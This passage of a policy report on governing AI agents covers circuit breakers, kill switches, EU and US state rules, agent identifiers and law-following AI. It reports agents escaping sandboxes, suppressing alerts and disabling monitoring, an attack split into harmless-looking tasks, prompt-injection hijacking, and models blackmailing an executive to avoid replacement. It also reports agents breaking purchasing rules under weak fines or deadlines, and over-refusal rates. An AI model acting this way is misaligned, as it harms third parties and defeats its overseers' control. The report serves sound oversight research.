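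Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. The fall had set off automatic checks at many trading firms, whose programs stopped buying or offered much lower prices. For some sell orders, the only bids left were token ones that firms post without expecting anyone to accept them, and a few shares sold for a cent. By 3 p.m. most shares were back near their old prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of minutes earlier.

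The market was down about 9% at its lowest point. According to Bloomberg data cited by ForexLive (2010), the fall erased $862 billion from the value of American shares in 20 minutes. Most of that loss was only on paper, since prices recovered the same afternoon. But an investor who had sold at half the earlier price got no relief, because a 50% drop fell short of the 60% cut-off.

Prosecutors took nearly five years to charge anyone, and the fund company was never charged. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large orders he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though economists dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

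### How regulators made the pause compulsory

American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, which the SEC first approved in 1988 after the crash of October 1987. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) explains that they did not halt trading in 2010 because the first trigger was a 10% fall and the market fell 9%. A 10% fall would not have halted trading either, because that trigger did not apply after 2:30 p.m. An exchange could also halt trading in an individual share, but other exchanges could keep trading it, sometimes at drastically lower prices.

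The SEC asked the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body, FINRA, to propose better rules, and approved the first on 10 June, five weeks after the crash. According to the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, the rule required the listing exchange to pause trading in any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, and every other American share and options market had to pause too.

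According to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*, a single mistaken trade could set off this breaker. In 2013 the exchanges therefore began replacing it with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades too far from the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For example, a large company's share averaging $50 might have a 5% band, which would block trades below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also approved new market-wide triggers in 2012. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 now each stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they come in the last 35 minutes of the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

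These breakers reliably stop trading, but it is less certain that they calm the market. The market-wide breaker halted trading four times in March 2020. Each time, exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds in time, although they had to nullify about 5,000 options trades that went through anyway. The New York Stock Exchange argued that the halts had reduced volatility. The SEC found the evidence inconclusive but saw no sign that the halts had done harm. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee thought the five-second pause of 2010 had worked well but could be too short in future if major news were driving the market.

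So a regulator took a technical measure that one exchange had built for itself, and the law now requires something similar of every American share market. Nobody has to prove an agreement, a guilty mind or a chain of causes before trading stops. But the SEC had advantages that few other regulators have:

- The E-mini traded on one exchange. Shares traded on many, but the SEC supervised all of them and could make a halt on one bind the rest.
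- Everyone could measure the trigger, a percentage change in price.
- The SEC had clear legal authority over the exchanges, which needed its approval to operate.

Stopping trading was also fairly safe, which helped. A shareholder who cannot sell for 15 minutes rarely suffers much, but an agent that freezes while opening a reservoir's gates to make room for a storm's runoff could cause a flood.

### Which of these conditions hold for agents

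No exchange stands between all the agents on the internet. Some settings come close, though.

| Setting | Where someone could stop the agents | Possible trigger | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| American share trading | Registered exchanges | Change in price | The SEC |
| Agents on one online marketplace | The marketplace | Spending, price jumps, repeated orders | The marketplace, and regulators where it operates |
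| Agents on one developer's servers | The developer | An agent leaving its sandbox or its task | The developer, and sometimes a court or government |
| Copies of an open model on private computers | Each owner's machine | Usually only the damage to a victim | Nobody who can reach them all |

The case of the fly book belongs in the second row. Amazon could have blocked any listing whose price had doubled in a week until the seller confirmed the new price. That would have stopped the two booksellers' formulas from raising the price long before it reached $23 million.

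The attack on Hugging Face belongs in the third row. OpenAI ran all the agents and could have stopped them by itself, but it did not realise what they were doing. When another agent escaped in September, its training run continued for two hours because no software connected the alarm to the off switch. A rule could require that connection without anyone having to solve the harder problem of making agents behave.

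AI agents may be able to interfere with the trigger for an automatic stop, whereas trading programs could not switch off the exchange's price feed. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites an October report by OpenAI that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An automatic stop therefore needs to run somewhere the agents cannot reach. Blycha and colleagues mention a platform that the chipmaker NVIDIA announced in September 2026, which can use separate hardware to quarantine an escaping agent. Such a platform protects outsiders only if the developer chooses to use it or the law requires it.

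### Delays, rate limits and shutdown duties

A transaction delay gives someone time to cancel. The American exchange IEX holds each incoming order for only 350 millionths of a second, to stop the fastest traders exploiting prices that are about to change. Other delays are long enough for a person to investigate. Since October 2024, British rules have let banks hold a payment they suspect of fraud for up to four working days. If PocketOS's cloud provider had delayed deletions by a day, PocketOS could have cancelled this one.

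A delay is useful only if somebody reviews the transaction before it goes through. An hour's wait would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, who was asleep when his agent agreed to the sponsorship in Davos. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whose work The Regulatory Review summarises, want developers to build agents that explain their plans to users before acting. That would make reviewing quicker, though a user who gets fifty plans a day will soon approve them without reading. Legislators could limit delays to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending large payments or publishing a model's files. But stealing data can be irreversible too, and a thief's request to read a file may look like a legitimate user's.

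Rate limits suit harms that come from volume. If the hospital in the earlier example limited each of the 1,000 agents to 10 requests a second, its booking server would receive 10,000 a second, just within its capacity. The hospital can set such a limit itself, without knowing why the agents are sending so many requests or who is at fault. But an owner can double their allowance by replacing one agent with two, so the limit has to apply to each owner rather than each agent, and the hospital needs to know who owns each agent.

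Rate limits would have done little to protect Hugging Face. The roughly 17,600 recorded actions were spread over five days, which is fewer than three a minute. California alleges that the attack took about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK, but even if every action fell within that time, the rate was only about five a minute, too low to stand out on a busy website. Limits on how many agents a test may start, or on which outside addresses they may contact, would have been more relevant.

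In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials require companies to shut down models that endanger human life or the economy. Anthropic has opposed building in switches that would stop a model completely, according to UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models*. It prefers to shut down the agent causing trouble or cut off the customer running it.

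Anthropic is right about most incidents. Thousands of businesses may depend on one model, and switching it off because one customer's agent is attacking a website would create a new multi-party harm. But a targeted shutdown fails when the fault is in the model itself, because other customers' agents will have the same fault and the developer would have to close accounts one by one. A developer needs both targeted and full shutdown controls, plus a plan for what happens to the hospitals and payment systems that lose the model.

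Neither kind of switch works on copies outside the developer's control. Blycha and colleagues cite an October 2026 report by Anthropic's researchers that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They propose a registry that ties each agent to a legal person and checks its actions against legal conditions while it runs. Revoking the agent's authority would then act as a legal kill switch. They list participants staying outside the scheme as one of its limits, and testing whether it works as an open question. A registry would help honest businesses turn away unregistered agents, but it would not stop an unregistered agent from breaking in.

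### What the European rules cover

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which customers can adapt to many tasks. The Act classes some of these models as carrying systemic risk, meaning they could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. According to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), developers of these riskier models must evaluate them, test them against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

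Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The recall power matters most for irreversible harm because the Commission can use it before anyone is hurt.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers show that they comply. The tendencies it lists for them to consider include colluding and conflicting with other AI systems, but it organises responsibility inside each company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If two developers' agents each behave acceptably alone but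 cause harm together, the risk owner at one company has no power over the other company's agents.

Article 73 of the Act covers incidents involving high-risk systems, such as those that help run power or water supplies. The provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. These reports cannot stop a harm that lasts nine seconds, but they can help authorities prevent similar harms later.

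The European Commission opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the guidance still appears to be in draft. The EU has meanwhile postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 will have little to apply to until they take effect. Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

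In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft guidance assumes one system and one event. They cite the pricing software at German petrol stations, where no single program failed, and a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers had split their work into tasks that each looked harmless without the context of the whole plan, so Anthropic's model carried them out. No single task would clearly count as a reportable incident under the draft. The paper calls for the guidance to cover harm that builds up through interaction, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents confidentially.

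Their criticism of the draft is fair, but the Act allows a broader reading than they suggest. It defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain serious harms, which could include a system that was only one of several causes. The guidance can interpret that definition but not narrow it. Outside reporting is probably the more important of their requests, since the provider of one agent may never learn what happened when it interacted with another company's agent.

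The Commission has already taken a broader view when deciding which systems are high-risk. Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines of May 2026 treat several AI systems as one if they serve a high-risk purpose together, including agents that coordinate linked actions. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment system into six small agents. It is harder to see how this would apply to agents with different owners who never planned a common purpose.

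### Three American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model.

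SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The phrase "materially contributes" can cover two developers whose models caused a disaster together, but "single incident" excludes losses that thousands of agents cause over months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's approach of disclosure and reporting. Illinois has also enacted safeguards. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, state rules in this field cover public disclosure of risks,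 outside audits and reports of critical incidents.

California may be able to prevent some future harm without a new statute. In its public nuisance suit against OpenAI, the state is asking a judge to order changes to the company's practices, arguing that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Such an order could require better sandboxes before another agent escapes. But the state filed the suit four months after the Hugging Face attack, and a judge would have to decide what counts as a safe test with little settled practice as a guide.

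### Asking a court to block a model

In a letter of 15 October 2026, Anthropic proposed that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, let officials ask a court to block the release of a model if testing shows a serious risk to society. Newsom had set up a group of experts in September to recommend safety requirements.

Anthropic has also circulated a more detailed draft federal bill. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess the leading developers and their models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, which no official could do without a judge's order. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or severely injured. It would also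 have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. UA.News' *Anthropic proposes blocking AI models if more than 50 people risk dying* notes that these figures resemble those in SB 53.

Involving a judge need not cause much delay, because American courts can issue a temporary order within a day. It also protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, which is a realistic worry. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls halted access to two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026, and that customers regained it on 1 July. The government can therefore already stop a model quickly, but it did so with a law meant for foreign trade rather than one written to stop AI models.

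The draft is poorly suited to harms from interaction. If trading agents that were all following instructions caused a crash like the one in 2010, the damage could easily exceed $1 billion, yet the crash would involve no weapon, cyberattack or escape. And if a danger appeared only when two companies' models interacted, an evaluator testing either model alone might find nothing to report.

Other proposals put the burden on the developer. Under a bill that senators of both parties discussed in September, the government could block a dangerous model, which would stay blocked until the company won a challenge in court. Anthropic's draft would instead keep the model available until the government won. Congress had not advanced the senators' bill after the election recess.

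Suppose a hearing on whether to block a model takes ten days, and the model is worth $100 million a day to its users. Blocking it by mistake for those ten days costs them $1 billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model would cause $200 billion of harm in that time, leaving it available has an expected cost of $2 billion, so it is better to block it before the hearing. But a judge might well decide that a 1% chance of harm is not "imminent". The case for blocking first is strongest for open models, since an order issued after publication achieves almost nothing.

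In an essay cited by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue against holding models back. They compare AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving, and say that broad access lets more people help build society's defences. This is persuasive for harms that arrive one at a time and leave time to learn. But seat-belt laws came after decades of crashes, and a country can't learn in the same way if the first catastrophe is too large to recover from.

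### Ignorance, ageing and capture

Regulators usually know less than the firms they supervise, a factor Shavell weighs in choosing between regulation and liability. For example, OpenAI had publicly reported only about a third of the cases in which California says the company lost control of its agents, and NPR reports that outside researchers had not found them all either. A regulator that learns of only a third of the incidents is likely to write rules for the wrong problems.

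But some rules require little knowledge of how a firm's systems work. The SEC did not have to understand any firm's trading program to require a pause after a 10% price move, because the circuit breaker responds to the price. A spending cap on a shopping agent likewise doesn't depend on how the agent chooses purchases. Where regulators do need inside knowledge, incident reports and outside evaluations can provide it, so regulators' lack of knowledge is partly a reason to require those first.

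Rules set in advance can also become outdated. Anthropic argued in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating AI go out of date within months, according to SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*. Circuit breakers had this problem too. The first trigger, set in 1988, was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, then roughly 12%. By October 1997 the trigger had been raised to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%, and trading stopped on a day that was bad but not a crash. Regulators switched to percentages soon afterwards.

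The limit up-limit down system needed even more changes. On 24 August 2015 it repeatedly paused trading in some shares while the market was recovering. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) counts fourteen amendments after the system began operating, and describes how later changes improved how trading reopened. The exchanges ran the system as a pilot for six years and gave the SEC data on its performance. AI rules could likewise start as pilots, with a review date and thresholds that an agency can change without a new statute, but six years is too long for AI. Rules can also be changed too soon, as when EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties before they had applied to anyone.

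The third objection is that the regulated firms may shape the rules to suit themselves. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the firms it supervises. The exchanges drafted the limit up-limit down plan and voted on its amendments. A fund managers' trade group complained to the SEC that only the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body had members on the committee running the plan, and argued that adding outsiders would reduce conflicts of interest. Even so, fund managers and brokers supported making the plan permanent. Exchanges lose business if investors stop trusting them, so their interests were fairly close to the public's. An AI developer may have much less to lose when its agents harm strangers.

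The News International points out that Anthropic would be subject to the bill it drafted. Because the draft sets high thresholds, developers would avoid most interventions, and they could pay their own evaluators. The evaluators' pay could not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The Commerce Department could remove much of that incentive by assigning evaluators itself and charging the developers a fee.

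Anthropic's 2025 framework would exempt smaller developers, with suggested cut-offs such as $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, so it does not fit the usual story of big firms burdening small rivals. The draft bill's override of state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting deserves the most suspicion. An industry that wants weaker rules would then have to persuade one federal department instead of several states. Technology groups reply that complying with different state laws is too expensive. That expense would matter a great deal to a start-up, but SB 53's main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford to file three versions of a report.

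## Traceable agents and agents that obey the law

A regulator can limit what each owner's agents do only if it knows who owns them. Traceability, the ability to establish afterwards which agent did what and for whom, would let a victim identify the owner without waiting for the owner to come forward. A more ambitious measure is law-following AI, meaning agents built to refuse to break the law even when their owners would gain from breaking it.

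### Identifying an agent and recording its authority

An agent identifier, like a car's number plate, lets someone find the owner but doesn't show how the agent behaves. Identifiers can use digital signatures to make forgery difficult. The owner keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Software signs each of the agent's messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. The check fails if even a single character has been changed. A body that others trust, such as a marketplace, confirms who the owner is and issues a certificate linking that owner to the public key.

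The identifier does not show what the owner allowed the agent to do, so the owner also signs a record of delegation, which sets out the permitted actions and an expiry date. An agent that hands part of the job to another firm's agent signs a further record. A court could then follow the chain of records back to the person who started it.

An interaction log records the agent's instructions, messages and actions with their times. A firm facing a lawsuit might want to edit its log. To make edits detectable, each entry can include a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry changes every later code. The firm could still recalculate all the codes, so it also has to regularly send the latest code to an outsider.

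### The reservoir flood with better records

Suppose the three companies in the reservoir case had kept all these records. Company A authorises its agent to operate the gates and to spend up to $500 a day on forecasts from any supplier. The agents still make the same errors. C's agent signs and sends a file with readings from only 20 of its 40 rain gauges, B's agent signs a confident forecast despite noticing the gap, and A's agent ignores the reservoir's own gauge.

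| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| B's identifier | Which company ran the forecasting agent | Whether B can pay |
| A's delegation to its agent | A let the agent buy from anyone | Whether a careful operator would have |
| C's signed file | C sent 20 of the 40 readings | Why the rest were missing |
| B's log | B's agent noticed the gap before it sent the forecast | Why it claimed to be confident anyway |
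| A's log | A's agent received the gauge readings and did nothing | Whether opening the gates then would have prevented the flood |

In the original example, nobody could trace B. If B can be traced, the factory owner could sue B, or A could try to recover B's $2.7 million share from it. A court would still have to apply the ordinary rules on causation.

C's signed file is better evidence than B's log, because B wrote the log and could have left out the note about the gap. Given the signed file, B could not pretend that C had sent all 40 readings, and C could not deny sending only 20.

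### What the records cannot show

An identifier belongs to a key rather than to a model. If B runs 50 copies of its agent with the same key, all 50 sign as one agent, and anyone who steals the key can sign as B. Someone who copies the agent without the key has an agent with no identifier. B can also rewrite its agent's instructions and keep the same identifier, even though the pricing experiments showed how much the set-up can change an agent's behaviour. The certificate could include a hash of the model and its instructions, but any edit would change the hash, so a new hash would not show whether B had corrected a spelling mistake or removed every safeguard.

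Identifiers, like the registry that Blycha and colleagues propose, cannot stop an unregistered agent from breaking in. An attacker can also hijack a registered agent by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads. The identifier would then lead the victim to an innocent company, and only a good log would show where the instructions came from.

Since agents can disguise what they are doing, as some of OpenAI's did, separate software that they cannot alter should record the log.

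Privacy is a more serious problem for people than for companies. A shopping agent's log could reveal its owner's illnesses, debts and politics, and a permanent identifier would let shops link purchases that the owner wanted to keep apart. An agent could use a different identifier with each shop, with a registrar keeping the owner's name and revealing it only under a court order. However, the registrar's list would attract hackers and governments that want to watch their citizens.

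If an agent handles 1,000 transactions a day and each produces 20 kilobytes of text, its logs take up about 7 gigabytes a year and cost a few dollars to store. Protecting the keys, answering requests for records and having lawyers read them cost far more. A small business would probably rely on its marketplace or software supplier for most of this work.

### Protocols and standards in 2026

Payment companies and online retailers have moved first, because they need to know whether a customer authorised a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates". A customer can sign for a particular basket of goods, or sign in advance for what an agent may buy and at what price. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, has agents sign their requests so that a shop can tell an approved shopping agent from an unknown bot.

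In April 2025, Google introduced Agent2Agent, a protocol for agents that work together, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to connect to it. The provider can choose to sign the card. The two payment protocols would help prove who placed an order, and a signed card would help identify the agent that took it. None of the three protocols gives an injured stranger, such as the factory owner, a right to see any firm's logs.

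Law could fill part of this gap. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. But the EU has postponed these requirements, and many shopping and forecasting agents would not count as high-risk anyway. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work in early 2026 on standards for identifying agents and controlling what they may do.

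### What agency law asks about third parties

Developers usually train AI systems to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare this approach with agency law. They find that computer scientists have focused on the agent and the person giving it instructions, whereas agency law also covers the people the agent deals with.

People dealing with an AI agent need to know whom it represents so that they can decide whether to do business and whom to hold responsible. Under American law, a human agent who names the client is not normally bound by the contract, but one who conceals the client is bound along with the client, which protects the other side. Software cannot be bound, so a seller who ships $50,000 of goods to an anonymous AI agent may have nobody to sue. Disclosure could also have helped in the reservoir case, because B might have taken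 more care or refused the order if it had known that a reservoir operator would rely on the forecast.

Agency law also requires loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what they asked for and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

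Riedl and Desai want developers to include disclosure and loyalty in agents' training. Disclosure is easier to check, because a marketplace can reject an order that doesn't name a buyer, while a disloyal purchase may look normal unless someone examines the offers the agent turned down.

### The argument for law-following AI

A human agent has to obey only lawful instructions. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, build on this rule. Their argument has six premises:

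1. AI agents will become able to do almost anything a person can do with a computer, including crimes such as extortion.
2. Human agents have legal duties of their own and remain liable for crimes their employers order. Software has no such duties, so an employer who replaces people with AI agents removes a check on his own conduct.
3. AI agents will not obey the law by default. Nobody knows how to make them follow a user's wishes reliably, and an agent that did so perfectly would break the law for a user who wanted it to. O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen".
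4. Penalties after the event are sometimes too weak. Victims may not detect the act or be able to prove what caused the harm, companies may be unable to pay, and legal immunity often protects governments and their officials.
5. AI systems can increasingly read and apply laws as legislators wrote them, so developers need not translate each law into code.
6. If an agent must follow something besides its user's wishes, democratically made law is more legitimate than values chosen by the developer, and courts can settle disputes about what it means.

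They conclude that the law should impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. In high-stakes settings, it should require developers or users to ensure that agents fulfill those duties. They point out that states already grant company charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that keep breaking the law.

The fifth premise seemed optimistic given the evidence at the time. In LegalBench, a 2023 set of tests, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Recall matters less now because newer models can look up laws. A bigger problem is that an agent can understand a law and break it anyway.

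The fourth premise is strongest for governments. An official who orders an unlawful search may face no lawsuit, and an AI agent would not resign in protest. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require agents to pass a test of whether they follow the law before governments could use them in sensitive roles. They are unsure what to require of private companies, which run most of the agents that could hurt strangers in markets and on networks. One of their milder options is to require companies to publish which laws their agents are told to follow and how well the agents follow them.

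The proposal also avoids much of the difficulty of proving criminal intent, because it focuses on the agent's actions. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. If an agent sends false invoices, a regulator could order changes without deciding whether the agent "knew" they were false.

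### Objections to law-following AI

**Vague and conflicting laws.** In Amazon's case against Perplexity, a shopping assistant that followed the trial judge's ruling would have stayed off Amazon, while one that correctly predicted the appeals court's ruling would have kept shopping there. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict how a court would decide, but an agent must not base its prediction on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. Prediction also gives little guidance on rules that rarely reach court, including many that bind governments. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes have to run a legal risk, as people do, but they don't say how large a risk is acceptable. When a case is doubtful and a lot is at stake, the agent should stop and ask a person.

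**Whose law applies.** New York bars landlords from setting rents with some software that is lawful in other states. An agent that manages buildings in several states could apply each state's rule to the buildings there. The choice is harder when a single act, such as publishing an article online, has effects in many places. If the agent always obeyed the strictest law, the most repressive government could decide what people elsewhere may publish.

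**Unjust laws.** In the 1850s, American federal law made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, so a law-following agent would have refused to help them. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that law is morally imperfect, but argue that in a republic it has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. This reply does not cover dictatorships, where law-following agents would make the ruler's orders easier to enforce. In a democracy, people could still break an unjust law without the agent's help, but that becomes less practical as they hand more of their work to software. The objection is much weaker for laws against fraud, violence and hacking, which is one reason to have agents follow those laws first.

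Another critic, in a discussion of the earlier post *Law-Following AI 1*, argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway. That depends on whose preferences it follows. Most people want fraud to be illegal, but an agent working for a fraudster would follow the fraudster's preferences.

**Excessive refusal.** O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5, which refused 85% to 99% of forbidden requests but also 15% to 29% of acceptable ones. Developers often choose suspicious-looking requests for such tests, so the rate of mistaken refusals in ordinary use is probably much lower. But when few requests are illegal, even a low rate can block more lawful requests than illegal ones. Suppose 10 requests in 10,000 are illegal, and an agent refuses 95% of those and 2% of the lawful ones. It stops about 10 illegal acts and blocks about 200 lawful ones.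 Customers might well switch to a less cautious product. Limiting the duty to serious offences would reduce these mistakes.

Obeying the law would not prevent every harm either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that lawmakers may not have forbidden some actions that are harmless when people take them but damaging at the speed or scale of AI.

### Whether agents keep to the law under pressure

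In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. In the strictest version, the instructions included a state regulation requiring purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. Three uncertified suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 and delivered within three days. The two certified ones charged $5,200 and $5,800 and took at least a week. The researchers ran each combination of model and instructions 25 times.

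When the instructions stated the requirement and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. Mistral Small did so 96% of the time and GLM 4.7 Flash 83%. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's fell to 48%.

The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so risking the fine was cheaper unless an audit was certain. When the fine rose to $7,200 and an audit became likely, Gemini 3 Flash again complied every time. It had obeyed a plain rule, but once it was given the penalty, it behaved like the firms in Shavell's theory that care only about money. The paper compares this with a well-known study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

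Five of the models still complied every time under the strict wording with the small fine, so Okamoto and colleagues go too far in saying that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models. A company should test its own model before deciding whether to tell it about fines.

Deadlines had the largest effect. In one version, where the fine was small and the user said the purchase was urgent, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow all applicable laws, whatever the user asked, restored Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%. GPT-OSS-120B reached only 45%, and three models stayed at zero.

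But these results came from a softer wording, which said only that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases. The paper treats that wording as not mandatory, so some agents may not have interpreted the regulation as binding. The models' overall compliance rates, from 43.5% to 89.5%, also include results from a version that said buyers could still use any supplier. The results under the strict wording are better evidence of lawbreaking. Most of the models were also openly available rather than leading commercial systems, and the experiment covered only one kind of purchase.

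Some results are encouraging for enforcement. When agents using the softer wording learned that another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92%. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning, which a reviewer reading the log could have noticed.

Other experiments involved more serious crimes. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave models access to email in simulated companies. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, and instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not stop it. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen in practice. In the *Institutional AI* experiment, written prohibitions had little effect on average, and immediate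 fines worked better.

A company can sometimes enforce a legal limit without relying on its agent to obey. A supplier either has a certificate or doesn't, so the company's ordering system could reject any purchase over $1,000 from a supplier without one. The agent could still recommend such a purchase but could not make it.

### Existing controls or new infrastructure

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes relying heavily on controls of that kind. Programs usually request services from each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), and whoever runs the service decides which requests to accept. A bank's API, for example, can refuse an agent's payment if it exceeds the customer's limit. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look for engineering methods to do both. They see no reason to manage software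 through rewards and punishments as if it were an employee. In their view, existing technical and legal governance can meet the law's requirements if developers keep improving value alignment, which means training AI systems to act in accordance with human values.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) is less confident. Employers control human agents by designing incentives, monitoring their work and enforcing the rules. Kolt doubts that these methods will work on AI agents, which make many decisions very quickly, and in ways nobody can fully interpret. A user might also tell an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online, without specifying which methods it may use, whether it may hire other agents or when it must ask permission. Kolt calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to establish who is liable for them.

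The toner experiment gives each side some support. Some agents responded to penalties and most violations were visible in the logs, so incentives and monitoring have some use. But a weak penalty made some models behave worse, and a company that relied on one sentence in the instructions to prevent violations would often have failed.

APIs work best when the service's owner has anticipated the dangerous request, such as the order to delete PocketOS's database. They offer much less protection against agents that look for weaknesses in them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. They also can't provide a court with a record of what passed between three other companies. Kolt is right that this requires new infrastructure, though much of it could use the signatures and access controls that online commerce already relies on.

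### Who would adopt these measures voluntarily

Shops and payment companies have the clearest reason to adopt identifiers and signed delegations, since they lose money when a customer denies authorising a purchase. Developers of shopping agents will cooperate if shops would otherwise block their agents. Companies will also keep logs, because engineers need them to find faults and insurers may ask for them. They have much less reason to share those logs with outsiders who might sue. A legislature could leave signature design to industry and concentrate on who must keep logs, how long they must keep them and who can see them.

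Developers already take small steps towards law-following AI. In 2023 Anthropic published principles for its Claude models that favoured responses less associated with illegal activity. In its 2025 specification, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws. Such rules help protect the companies and their customers from lawsuits, and a business that wants to stay within the law would gladly buy an agent that does too. The academic work is at an early stage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a meeting of more than forty scholars and is not meant to present a consensus.

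However, customers will not reliably insist on safety. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites a prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could credibly make them safe, and notes that this has not happened. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some demand for AI henchmen from people who profit from breaking the law and do not expect to be caught. An open model with its safeguards removed would suit them.

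Government agencies may also be slow to volunteer. An agency under pressure for quick results has less to fear from lawsuits than a company, and an AI agent that refuses unlawful orders would limit the officials who choose it. A legislature would probably have to make the tests compulsory for agencies.

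## Harm from competition in which no one breaks the law

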